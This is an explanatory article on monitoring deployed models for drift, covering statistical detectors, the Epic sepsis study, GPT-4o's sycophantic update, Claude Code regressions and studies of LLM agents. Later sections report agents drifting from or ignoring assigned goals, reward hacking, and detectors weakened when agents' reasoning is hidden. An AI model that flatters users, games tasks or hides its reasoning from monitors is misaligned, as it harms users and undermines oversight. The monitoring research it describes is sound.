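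Engineers can also train a second model, a *domain classifier*, to tell old cases from new ones. They mix complaints from two months, train the classifier on half of them and test it on the rest. Accuracy near 50% means it can't tell the months apart. Given only the score bands in the example, the best possible classifier would label low scores "old" and high scores "new", and would be right 55% of the time. On 10,000 test complaints, random guessing would rarely be right more than 51% of the time.

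An advantage of this method is that staff can read the complaints the classifier scores as most likely to be new, and may recognise what has changed. However, Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, warns against including any input that simply rises with time, because it lets the classifier separate two periods even when nothing relevant has changed. A complaint's reference number is one such input.

All four methods compare inputs or scores, so none can detect a change in which complaints supervisors escalate if customers keep writing the same kinds of complaints.

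### Following errors as they happen

Detecting that kind of change requires labels, which for the complaints company means the record of escalations. The Drift Detection Method (DDM), which João Gama and colleagues published in 2004, follows a model's errors one prediction at a time. After i predictions, let pᵢ be the share that were wrong. Its standard deviation is:

sᵢ = √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / i)

The method stores p and s from the point where their sum was lowest, as p_min and s_min. It then applies two rules:

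- Give a warning if pᵢ + sᵢ ≥ p_min + 2 × s_min.
- Raise an alarm if pᵢ + sᵢ ≥ p_min + 3 × s_min.

Suppose the model has been wrong on 10% of 1,000 complaints, and this is its best point so far. Then s_min is 0.0095 and the alarm level is 0.128. If the error rate jumps to 20%, the alarm comes after about 240 more complaints. If the model had instead held a steady 10% error rate over 10,000 complaints, the alarm would take about 640 more, because the new errors would have less effect on the overall error rate.

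ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, deals with this by discarding old results. Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published it in 2007. It keeps a window of n recent results and tries different ways of cutting the window into an older part of size n₀ and a newer part of size n₁. In its simplest version, it raises an alarm and drops the older part if their averages differ by more than:

ε = √(ln(4n/δ) / 2m), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

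The setting δ controls the risk of a false alarm. If δ is 0.002 and each part has 1,000 results, the averages must differ by about 12 percentage points to trigger an alarm, so a rise in errors from 10% to 20% would not be enough. With 2,000 results in each part, the threshold falls to 9 points and the same rise would trigger an alarm. Versions used in practice have a lower threshold and detect changes sooner.

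Neither detector can find a change until the labels arrive. When Oda delayed the labels by 1,000 cases, a similar detector found changes exactly 1,000 cases later. The complaints company waits up to 30 days to learn whether a supervisor escalated a complaint, and another 10,000 complaints arrive in that time.

### False alarms and repeated testing

A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing has changed. If the company tests 20 inputs every day, it should expect one false alarm a day, or about 30 a month, and staff would soon stop reading the alarms.

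The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Twenty inputs over 30 days make 600 tests, so each would need a p-value below about 0.008% to raise an alarm. This keeps the chance of any false alarm in the month below 5%, but makes small changes much harder to detect.

Singh reports that the correction substantially reduced false alarms for three detectors, but the study's detailed results show the same number of false alarms with and without it. They also show less than one false alarm in 30 days for the uncorrected KS test, although separate tests on 14 independent inputs could have produced a false alarm on as many as half of those days. The study is therefore weak evidence about the correction's effect.

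Repeatedly testing a growing sample causes false alarms. Ackerman, Raz and colleagues (2021) explain in *Automatically detecting data drift in machine learning classifiers* that an ordinary test is valid only if people fix the sample size in advance and don't look at the result until they reach it. An engineer who reruns the test every morning will eventually get a significant result even if the data hasn't changed.

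Sequential tests let people check for changes after each case. One type works like a series of bets that the data have changed, starting with a stake of 1. If the data haven't changed, the bets are at best fair, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the monitoring continues. Oda tried a method of this type, which raised no false alarms but took about 20% longer to detect real changes than repeated ordinary tests. In borderline cases, the repeated tests gave a definite answer in 63% of runs, but those answers were split almost evenly between two opposite conclusions.

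### How the detectors compare

Rabanser and colleagues carried out an influential early comparison of methods for detecting shifts in data in 2018. They altered two standard sets of small images in ten ways, for example by adding noise, rotating pictures or removing some images from one class. They also varied how many new images the detectors received. The table shows how often three of the methods detected a shift.

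| New images | KS tests on the model's own outputs | MMD on compressed images | Domain classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 20% | 1% |
| 100 | 47% | 43% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 61% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 79% | Not tested | 67% |

The best method overall was to run KS tests on the image classifier's own output probabilities, with a Bonferroni correction. This is convenient because a company with a deployed model already has these probabilities. With 1,000 images, the method detected 96% of large shifts and 40% of small ones, though these percentages depend heavily on the artificial shifts the researchers chose.

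More recent comparisons have focused on stream detectors. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) tested 14 detectors on seven real datasets. They shuffled each dataset to remove any existing drift, introduced a change at a random point, and repeated this 50 times for each type of change. SEED and STEPD, which both compare recent errors with older ones, did well most consistently. Gradual changes were harder to detect than sudden ones.

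Their results also show that a detector's performance depends heavily on what data it receives. ABCD(X), which used only the inputs, ranked first on every dataset when the researchers abruptly reordered the inputs, but its average rank was 13th out of 14 when they changed the labels instead. The researchers gave the other detectors every label immediately, which few organisations could do.

Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, tested ten detectors on 16 datasets and found none that was best on every measure. ADWIN found the most changes and was among the fastest, but was prone to false alarms. DDM raised fewer false alarms but was slower. DDM did much worse in Oda's tests, raising alarms on 80% of runs in which nothing had changed.

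The results probably conflict because the detectors were monitoring different models. Iovine and colleagues ran DDM on one artificial data stream with three prediction models. On average, false alarms came about 238,000 cases apart with one model, 23,000 with another and 1,400 with the third. To find out how often a detector will raise false alarms, a company therefore has to try it on its own model, using data from past months that it believes were stable.

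Oda also proposes a detector that separates a change in the inputs from a change in the relation between inputs and labels. It made no mistakes in 40 runs on Oda's own benchmark, but with so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 9%. The case for making the distinction is stronger than the evidence for this detector. In one of Oda's tests, the relation between inputs and labels changed, and retraining raised accuracy from 60% to 86%. In another, only the inputs changed, and retraining with 2,000 new labels raised accuracy by 0.2 percentage points.

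### Estimating accuracy before the labels arrive

Engineers who can't wait for labels often estimate accuracy from the model's confidence. A model is well *calibrated* if about 90% of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence turn out to be right. Its expected accuracy then equals its average confidence. If the complaints model is 95% confident about 8,000 complaints and 60% confident about the other 2,000, it should be right on about 88% of all 10,000.

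This works less well when one class is rare. Supervisors escalate only 5% of complaints, so a model could be badly overconfident about those while its average confidence across all complaints still looked reasonable. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) argues that existing methods perform poorly on the imbalanced data common in medical imaging, and proposes adjusting the confidence separately for each class.

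Ackerman and colleagues use confidence only to detect that something has changed. They trained image classifiers without one class of pictures, then gradually mixed those pictures in. In one example, their test detected the change once the unfamiliar pictures made up 7% of the total. Average confidence can rise as well as fall when unfamiliar pictures are added, because a model can assign high confidence to a wrong answer.

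Label-shift correction estimates how common each label has become. Lipton and colleagues start from the model's known error rates, which they arrange in a table called a confusion matrix. For a yes-or-no label, their equation becomes:

share flagged = (hit rate × q) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − q))

where q is the true share of positive cases. Suppose the complaints model flags 80% of the complaints that supervisors will escalate and 5% of the others. At the usual escalation rate of 5%, it flags 8.75% of all complaints. This month it flags 12.5%. Solving for q gives (0.125 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 10%, so the company can estimate that the escalation rate has doubled without waiting 30 days. It can also estimate that the share of flagged complaints that supervisors will escalate has risen from 46% to 64%.

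The calculation requires the training data to contain examples of every label, and the model to flag escalated complaints at a different rate from the rest. Its most demanding assumption is that, within each group, complaints still look the way they used to. Lipton and colleagues state that the task is impossible without some assumption about what has stayed the same.

Both methods fail under concept drift. If a new manager changes what supervisors escalate, customers still write the same complaints, so the model produces the same scores with the same confidence. The company still estimates 88% accuracy and a 5% escalation rate, but both figures are now wrong because they depend on a link between scores and escalations that the company measured before the manager arrived.

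*Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) describes a method for estimating the accuracy and calibration of several models from 20 to 100 labelled cases and 1,000 unlabelled ones. Its main experiments drew both sets from the same distribution, so the company would need labels from the current month, not last year's. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the cases that a domain classifier rates most likely to come from the new data. If the model gets many of these wrong, the shift is probably harmful, though accuracy on such unusual cases doesn't measure the model's overall accuracy.

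### Checking a model against outcomes: the Epic sepsis study

The surest way to check a model's accuracy is to compare its predictions with what later happened. In 2018, Epic, a company that makes software for hospital records, released a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Early treatment saves lives, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on past records from the University of Michigan's hospitals.

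The study covered 27,697 adult patients and 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. The model had calculated a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes. The researchers identified sepsis independently of the model, using official surveillance criteria, diagnosis codes and signs of organ failure, and found it in 2,552 stays, or 7%.

The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63. This is the chance that a randomly chosen hospital stay with sepsis has a higher score than one without, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With alerts set at a score of 6 or more, the model missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%). It raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%), and only about one in eight of these involved sepsis. Only 183 of the sepsis patients it identified had not already received timely antibiotics, so it added little to what doctors had noticed themselves.

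Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported that Epic disputed the study. The disagreement was partly about what the model should predict. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of when sepsis begins. Epic had relied on billing codes, which the researcher considered too imprecise to be useful to patients or hospitals.

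Later studies confirmed that the model's performance varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites validations with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals that found worse results where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Epic released a second version in November 2022. Hospitals train it on their own patients, and it uses a clinical definition of sepsis, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

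*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the new version with the old one on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. The new version was clearly better, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. But at a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. That threshold ranged from a score of 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases or get far more alerts. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old version.

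Even outcomes can mislead once doctors act on a model. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated a model whose true accuracy never changed but whose alerts led doctors to treat more patients successfully. When the chance of treatment rose by 16 percentage points, the share of alerts that appeared correct fell by about 65% of its true value. They propose this correction:

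corrected share = observed share − (effect of the model on the outcome rate / share of cases with an alert)

Suppose the complaints company fast-tracks 10% of complaints, supervisors escalate 30% of those, and early help prevents escalation in 2% of all complaints. The effect is −0.02, so the corrected share is 0.30 + 0.02/0.10, or 50%. The 2% is hard to estimate because doing so requires data on everything that influences both which complaints get early help and which would have been escalated without it, and nobody can be certain of having all that data.

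The opposite bias can make a model look more accurate than it is. In the 2026 sepsis study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert could prompt those orders and so make the prediction look correct. Sepsis rates didn't change after the new version arrived, which suggests the effect was small.

### Harmless drift and silent failure

Drift detectors can flag harmless changes. *A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples* (2022) found statistically significant drift in a company's inputs and predictions while the models' performance stayed stable. Rabanser and colleagues found a shift between the official training and test images of a well-known set of handwritten digits, where the sixes in one group leaned slightly further to the right. The p-value was far below their corrected threshold, but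 the difference didn't affect the classifier's accuracy.

A team can reduce such false alarms by checking a few labelled cases before it retrains the model. Detectors can also miss a real problem, and no setting will make them catch a model that had the wrong target from the start if nothing changes afterwards. If the complaints model predicted every escalation perfectly, and customers and supervisors behaved as before, the stability index would stay near zero and DDM would have no errors to count, no matter how many customers in danger were waiting in the ordinary queue.

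The same could have happened with the sepsis model. The Michigan study covers a single period, so it can't show whether the model had got worse or had always performed that poorly there. If it was always poor, a hospital that used its first month as the baseline would have seen stable scores and a stable number of alerts, even though the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases in both the baseline month and the month compared with it. The researchers found the problem by looking up which patients had developed sepsis. The complaints company would find its problem by phoning customers in the ordinary queue.

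## Detecting changed behaviour in language models and agents

Suppose the complaints company also starts using a language model, run by an outside supplier, to draft replies to customers. Its written purpose is to tell each customer accurately what will happen next, and to pass anyone who seems to be in danger to the fast-track team. A few months later the drafts become warmer. They now include assurances that everything will be sorted out, but no longer include a question about whether the customer can still pay the rent. Customers rate the replies highly, and no label arrives after 30 days to show that anything is wrong.

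### Why the usual detectors fail on text

The stability index requires score bands, and DDM requires a record of whether each prediction was right. A drafted letter has no score band, and there may be dozens of good ways to write it. Engineers could train a domain classifier to tell this month's drafts from last month's, but it would succeed just as easily if the model had only started writing shorter sentences. Changing "we will refund you" to "we may refund you" hardly alters the text but could matter a great deal to the customer.

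It is fairly cheap to detect that something about a model has changed. Language models write in small pieces of text called tokens, calculating a probability for each possible next token. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a system that queried suppliers' models every hour and looked for sudden shifts in these probabilities. It found 37 suspected changes across 29 services from seven suppliers, 34 of them in models with public weights, which users might expect to stay the same. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists possible causes of such changes, including fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and new system prompts.

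An alarm like this is a good reason to run other tests, but it can't show whether the drafts have got worse. The company has five main signals for judging that.

| Signal | What people compare | Main sources of error |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt set | Replies to the same prompts at different times | Random variation; prompts that no longer resemble real use |
| Grader | Each reply with a written standard | The grader's mistakes; questions missing from its marking guide |
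| Live comparison | Two versions, each used by a random group of people | People may like replies that don't help them |
| Removing one change at a time | The whole system with and without that change | A fault with two separate causes survives the removal of either |
| User reports | What users got with what they expected | Few users report problems, and some can't see them |

### Rerunning a fixed set of prompts

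The company could keep 200 old complaints, including some from customers in danger, and have the model draft replies to them every week and after every known change. Software engineers call this regression testing.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, made the idea that a language model's behaviour can change after deployment widely known. They gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same questions and found that its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones had fallen from 84.0% to 51.1%. Journalists asked whether ChatGPT was getting dumber, but one of the researchers told Scientific American (*Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*) that it was very hard to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

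The first version of the study used only prime numbers. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* added composite numbers and found that the March model almost always answered "prime" and the June model almost always "composite". On a list of primes, the first habit scores nearly 100% and the second nearly zero, but neither requires any ability to test for primes. The critics concluded that the model's behaviour had changed but the study gave no evidence that it had become less capable. They also objected that the study counted code as a failure if the model put explanatory text around it, without checking whether the code was correct.

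The 84.0% and 51.1% come from a later version of the study, which tested equal numbers of primes and composites. This removes the most obvious flaw, but the test included easy composites, such as multiples of 2 and 5, whereas the critics had left out any number with a prime factor below 30. The June model still answered "composite" to nearly everything, which scores about 50% on a balanced list. It also no longer worked step by step when asked to, and its average answer fell from 638 characters to four.

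The distinction between behaviour and capability matters when choosing a remedy, since a new prompt may restore a behaviour that the model is still capable of. It matters less for detection because, as the critics themselves pointed out, a change in behaviour can break a product built on the model. If the model doesn't ask about the rent, its ability to do so doesn't help a customer in danger.

### Variation between runs

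Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an unchanged model can pass a test one day and fail it the next. Chandrahas (2026) notes in *evalci* that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

Suppose 168 of the company's 200 test complaints get an acceptable draft in March and 160 do in June, a fall from 84% to 80%. If nine complaints went from pass to fail and one went from fail to pass, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in fifty. If 24 got worse and 16 got better, the fall is still four points, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven more than one time in four.

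*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing models question by question instead of by their averages. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that the randomness in a model's answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. Running every prompt several times and averaging the results can therefore reveal much smaller differences.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, worked out how small a change such a test can detect. One set of prompts, with 30 questions in six wordings each, measured whether a model turns down resources or access that its task doesn't need. Kaplan ran the set twice on each of 40 unchanged model configurations, and the two runs typically differed by about three percentage points. The test could reliably detect a drift of about three points in a model that gave the desired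 answer 95% of the time, but the drift had to reach 6.5 to 11 points in models with more variable answers. Halving the smallest detectable drift takes four times as many questions. Adding wordings of the same question helps less than adding questions, because a model tends to answer the different wordings alike.

### A drift that one setting hid

Kaplan then caused drift deliberately. The main model was Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that can write out its reasoning before it answers. Kaplan fine-tuned copies of it on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful training answers, and compared each copy with one trained only on correct answers. The table shows the change in how often the model turned down unneeded resources and how often it gave harmful answers to new medical questions.

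| Harmful share of training answers | Change with reasoning on | Change with reasoning off | Harmful medical answers, on | Harmful medical answers, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 2% | 42% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 7% | 54% |

The copy trained on 75% harmful answers would have passed a regression test run with reasoning on. If its operator later turned reasoning off to save money, the harmful answers would have appeared without any further change to the model. The complaints company should therefore test the model with the settings it uses, and test it again before changing them.

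An overall score can hide drift too. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, Kaplan found clear shifts in two of them but no change in the combined score. The experiments used only two small models and deliberately harmful training, so they don't show how often an ordinary update causes hidden drift.

### Errors that graders add

Staff can't read thousands of test replies every week, so companies often have another language model grade them, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec tests. *SpecEval* averaged the scores of three graders. Averaging reduces the effect of one grader's quirks but not of mistakes that all three make.

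*Verus-SpecGym* (2026) measured how often a model misjudges its own work by comparing its judgements with the results of test cases. A coding model, gpt5.3-codex, wrote formal descriptions of what 527 programs should do, then judged whether each description was correct. It wrongly rejected 26 of the 336 descriptions that passed testing (8%) and wrongly accepted 49 of the 191 that failed (26%).

Suppose the complaints company's grader made mistakes at the same rates, and the true share of acceptable drafts fell from 90% to 80%. The share it marked acceptable would fall from about 86% to 79%, only two-thirds of the real decline. Constant biases can therefore make real drift look smaller. Kaplan's argument that a grader's biases cancel out if they are the same before and after a change is true in the sense that such biases don't create drift where there is none.

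The grader may also change, particularly if an outside supplier runs it. The company can check by keeping a few hundred old drafts and regrading them each time. When Kaplan graded 600 replies twice, 98.5% got the same label. If the share of the company's old drafts that got the same label fell well below its usual level, the company would investigate the grader first.

Human graders are also an imperfect standard. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), research assistants and GPT-5 graded conversations for behaviours such as flattery and encouraging delusions. The correlation between two people's scores for individual behaviours was only 0.41, and each person agreed more closely with GPT-5 than with the other person. Despite this weak agreement on single replies, the main results stayed the same whichever grader the researchers used.

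### Live comparisons, removals and user reports

A live comparison, often called an A/B test, works like a comparison with a holdout group but usually lasts only days or weeks, so it can miss harm that appears more slowly. However, it covers real requests that nobody thought to include in a prompt set.

If a system has got worse after several changes, engineers can remove one change at a time and rerun the tests. For ten new lines in a system prompt, this takes ten runs, whereas testing every combination would take 1,024. This method can expose a line that does harm only alongside others, which testing each line alone would miss.

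User reports can reveal faults that no one was looking for, but the people who send them are not a random sample of users. A company also has to know how many complaints it normally gets to tell whether this week's number is unusual.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

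OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their responses with several reward signals and adjusting the models to produce more of what scores well. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

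OpenAI's offline tests, which it runs without live users, generally looked good, and people in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. But the A/B test measured ratings, among other things, and training had just rewarded the model for earning good ones. This is another case of Goodhart's law, so the good A/B result was weak evidence that the update helped anyone.

Some of the expert testers who tried the model before launch said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy in particular, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, and explicitly discouraged sycophancy in its Model Spec, but none of its launch tests measured it. Managers had to choose between the testers' vague unease and favourable numbers, and they launched the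 update.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later added sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to block launches over behavioural problems even when A/B results look good.

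This is OpenAI's own account, and outsiders can't check how much each change contributed. The failure to test for sycophancy is easier to believe, since the company had little reason to invent it. A team at the complaints company could make the same mistake by choosing whichever drafts customers rate highest. It would need to test separately whether the drafts still ask about danger, and be able to stop a launch if they don't.

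### Anthropic's report on Claude Code

Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt in April 2026, after weeks of complaints that the tool had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product. These changes did not affect the company's API, through which other firms' software uses its models.

| Change | Dates in 2026 | Effect | Why Anthropic released it |
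|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Users found the tool less intelligent | Tests showed a slight loss, which staff accepted in return for speed |
| Fault in deleting old reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices | It appeared only after a session had been idle for over an hour |
| Instruction to write less | 16 April to 20 April | Worse code | Several weeks of tests showed no decline |

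Anthropic intended to delete the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session, so that the session would resume faster. A bug deleted it again at every later turn, so the model had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Human and automated reviews, several kinds of software test and internal use all failed to catch the bug. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, and finding the cause took more than a week.

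The instruction to write less limited the model to 25 words between actions and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, the two models they tried. With enough tests, one may show a drop by chance, but a similar result on two models makes that less likely.

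If a model's task completion rate falls from 80% to 77%, a team needs to run about 2,900 tasks on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Running the same tasks on both versions can reduce this to about 780, if 6% of tasks go from success to failure and 3% go the other way. A team that runs 200 tasks and sees no significant decline has learned very little about a drop of this size.

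### Which signal found the fault

| Signal | GPT-4o | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Generally good | A slight loss from lower effort, nothing from the other changes |
| Live comparison | Favoured the update | Not reported |
| Staff using the product | Some testers felt something was off | Did not reproduce the faults at first |
| User reports | Helped reveal the problem within days | Led to the investigation |
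| Removing one change at a time | Not reported | Revealed the 3% drop |

OpenAI recognised its problem with GPT-4o about three days after the rollout began, whereas the first Claude Code change lasted 34 days. The GPT-4o fault was obvious and reached everyone at about the same time. The Claude Code changes affected different users on different dates, so the complaints were inconsistent, and Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing them from normal variation in feedback.

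User feedback helped cause the change in GPT-4o's behaviour and also helped correct it. Thumbs-up ratings and written complaints could conflict because a rating records whether someone liked one answer, while a complaint can describe a pattern over many conversations.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an audit by one user, Stella Laurenzo, of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls, the steps in which the model uses other software. She found that Claude had shifted from studying code before editing it to editing first. Anthropic's report doesn't confirm all of her claims, but the symptoms it describes match hers. A company can count tool calls automatically, without judging every answer.

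User reports reveal a fault only if someone notices it. InfoQ quotes a commenter who pointed out that people see a drop in quality while working with the tool, but that in an automated process it may stay hidden until several tasks later. Agents often run in automated processes.

### Agents that depart from their task during long runs

An agent can drift within a single job, even if nobody changes the model, its prompt or its settings. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Technical Report*, using a simulated investment firm. They told an agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and the simulation forced it to choose between the two. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent received news and emails that favoured the other goal but never directly ordered it to switch.

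The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 random variations of each run. Their main score compares each run with a baseline run without pressure:

drift = share of budget invested as instructed in the baseline − share invested as instructed under pressure

An agent that invests 80% of its budget as instructed in the baseline and 60% under pressure has a drift score of 0.2. With a prompt that only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. A prompt that told the agent to ignore everything except its goal reduced drift significantly.

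That was not enough in another test, where the agents first pursued profit as a temporary step and then had to return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a temporary phase of only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never made investments against its original goal in 240 runs, although in the hardest conditions it kept a few shares that it should have sold. All the models drifted more by failing to sell old investments than by making new ones, so a monitor that checked only new actions would have missed much of the drift.

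Arike and colleagues tried to find the cause of drift by changing the agents' records. Filling the record with one long, meaningless message caused little drift, so distance from the original instructions was probably not the main cause. Filling it with examples of the agent giving meaningless replies caused much more drift. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, but most of the correlations used to support this explanation were not statistically significant.

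*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, using ten variations of each run. GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no drift over 30 quarters of pressure. Each model then took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. Versions that reasoned before acting did better, but only the two GPT-5 models consistently returned to the assigned goal.

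New instructions can also fail to take effect. When the researchers rewrote the system prompt halfway through a run to reverse the goal, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old one. An organisation that authorises a new purpose therefore has to check that agents already running are following it.

Menon and colleagues also tested the agent in a simulated emergency department, with five variations of each run. They told it to put insured patients first, and pressured it with messages and deaths that favoured treating the sickest first. The drift score was the number of pairs of patients in the wrong order, divided by the largest number possible. With two insured and two uninsured patients, at most four pairs can be wrong. If the agent puts one uninsured patient ahead of both insured ones and the other behind them, two pairs are wrong and the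 score is 0.5.

The effect of taking over from a drifting agent depended heavily on the setting, so the investment results may not carry over to other work. The drift score is also limited because it measures whether an agent follows its instruction, not whether the instruction is good. In the hospital example, an agent that saved the sickest patient would score badly.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and both studies used artificial conflicts between two simple goals. But the takeover experiment is easy to copy. Suppose the complaints company has an agent that works through the ordinary queue overnight looking for customers in danger, and its log shows that it has started closing easy complaints instead. Engineers could give one new agent that log and another only the written instructions, then have both handle the same 100 complaints. If the agent with the log flags fewer customers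 in danger, the company should start new agents without the old log.

### Satisfying the words of a request but not its intent

An agent can do the task it was given without serving the task's purpose. For example, an agent asked to leave no complaint unanswered by morning could send every customer an automatic acknowledgement. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) argue in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* that the same fault occurs in deployed agents when a request leaves part of the user's intention unstated.

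Researchers built a small detector for records of agents working at a computer's command line. It turns each record into a list of 128 numbers, then uses a simple formula to estimate whether the agent cheated. On 690 test records, with the threshold set to give false alarms on 5% of honest runs, the detector caught 83% of the cheating. A grader based on a large language model caught 71% under the same conditions. The researchers roughly estimated that the detector cost about one ten-thousandth as much per record as the grader.

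Even so, most alarms could be false if cheating is rare. If 100 of 10,000 runs involve cheating, a detector with these rates catches 83 and wrongly flags 495 honest runs, so about one alarm in seven is correct.

The detector also depended heavily on the agent's written reasoning. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the commands and their results, the detector caught 9% of the cheating. A new version trained without the reasoning caught 23%. On the wider dataset, graders based on large language models fell from 62% to 44% without the reasoning. An agent that gives innocent explanations, or none, would therefore be much harder to catch.

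The researchers told the cheating agents in this dataset to cheat, then removed those instructions and most references to them from the records. Agents that cheat without encouragement may leave different traces. The complaints company could avoid some of this difficulty by checking results, for example by counting how many customers write again about the same problem after receiving an answer.

### Whether tests of a model can show how a deployed system behaves

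Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, argue that results on a model can't establish how a product built on it will behave. They write behaviour in use as:

B = f(M, S, C)

M is the model, S is everything built around it, such as prompts, memory, tools and the user's screen, and C is the context, including the users, the task and human oversight. In one example, two clinics use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. One passes on the model's first answer, while the other makes it ask about the patient's medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. The clinics' systems behave differently although M is the same, so testing M alone cannot distinguish them.

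Testing a model through its API can miss changes in the products built on it. Claude Code became worse while Anthropic's API was unaffected, so a test through the API would have found nothing. Kirgis and colleagues also found differences between OpenAI's API and the ChatGPT interface, using 56 conversations of 20 turns each in which a second model played a troubled user. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the interface, while ChatGPT-5 showed somewhat more in the interface. OpenAI's documentation presents the API models as the ones in ChatGPT, but outsiders can't confirm that they were identical.

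Kirgis and colleagues also compared their October 2025 results for ChatGPT-5 with those of an August test that used the same API and model name. In August, harmful behaviours were about ten times as common as helpful ones, but by October the helpful ones were far more common. There were only 14 opening prompts, but a reversal that large is hard to attribute to chance, so even a test of the right system can go out of date within weeks.

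Vishwarupe and colleagues tested three models in four set-ups, collecting 180 transcripts, to see how much the set-up affects a model's behaviour. One set-up included a prompt telling the model to help users check its answers. On a scale from 0 to 2, this raised Claude Opus 4.7's score for such help from 0.42 to 2.00, while GPT-4o's stayed at 0.33. A company therefore can't assume that a prompt that works with one model will work with its replacement. The researchers also found that none of 16 widely used benchmarks measured this kind of help.

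Operators already measure real use through A/B tests and usage records, but Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that these don't replace benchmarks, because clicks, retention and completed tasks show whether a product meets the operator's goals, not whether it helps users check what they are told. The GPT-4o update supports their argument, since OpenAI measured real people's reactions and still drew the wrong conclusion.

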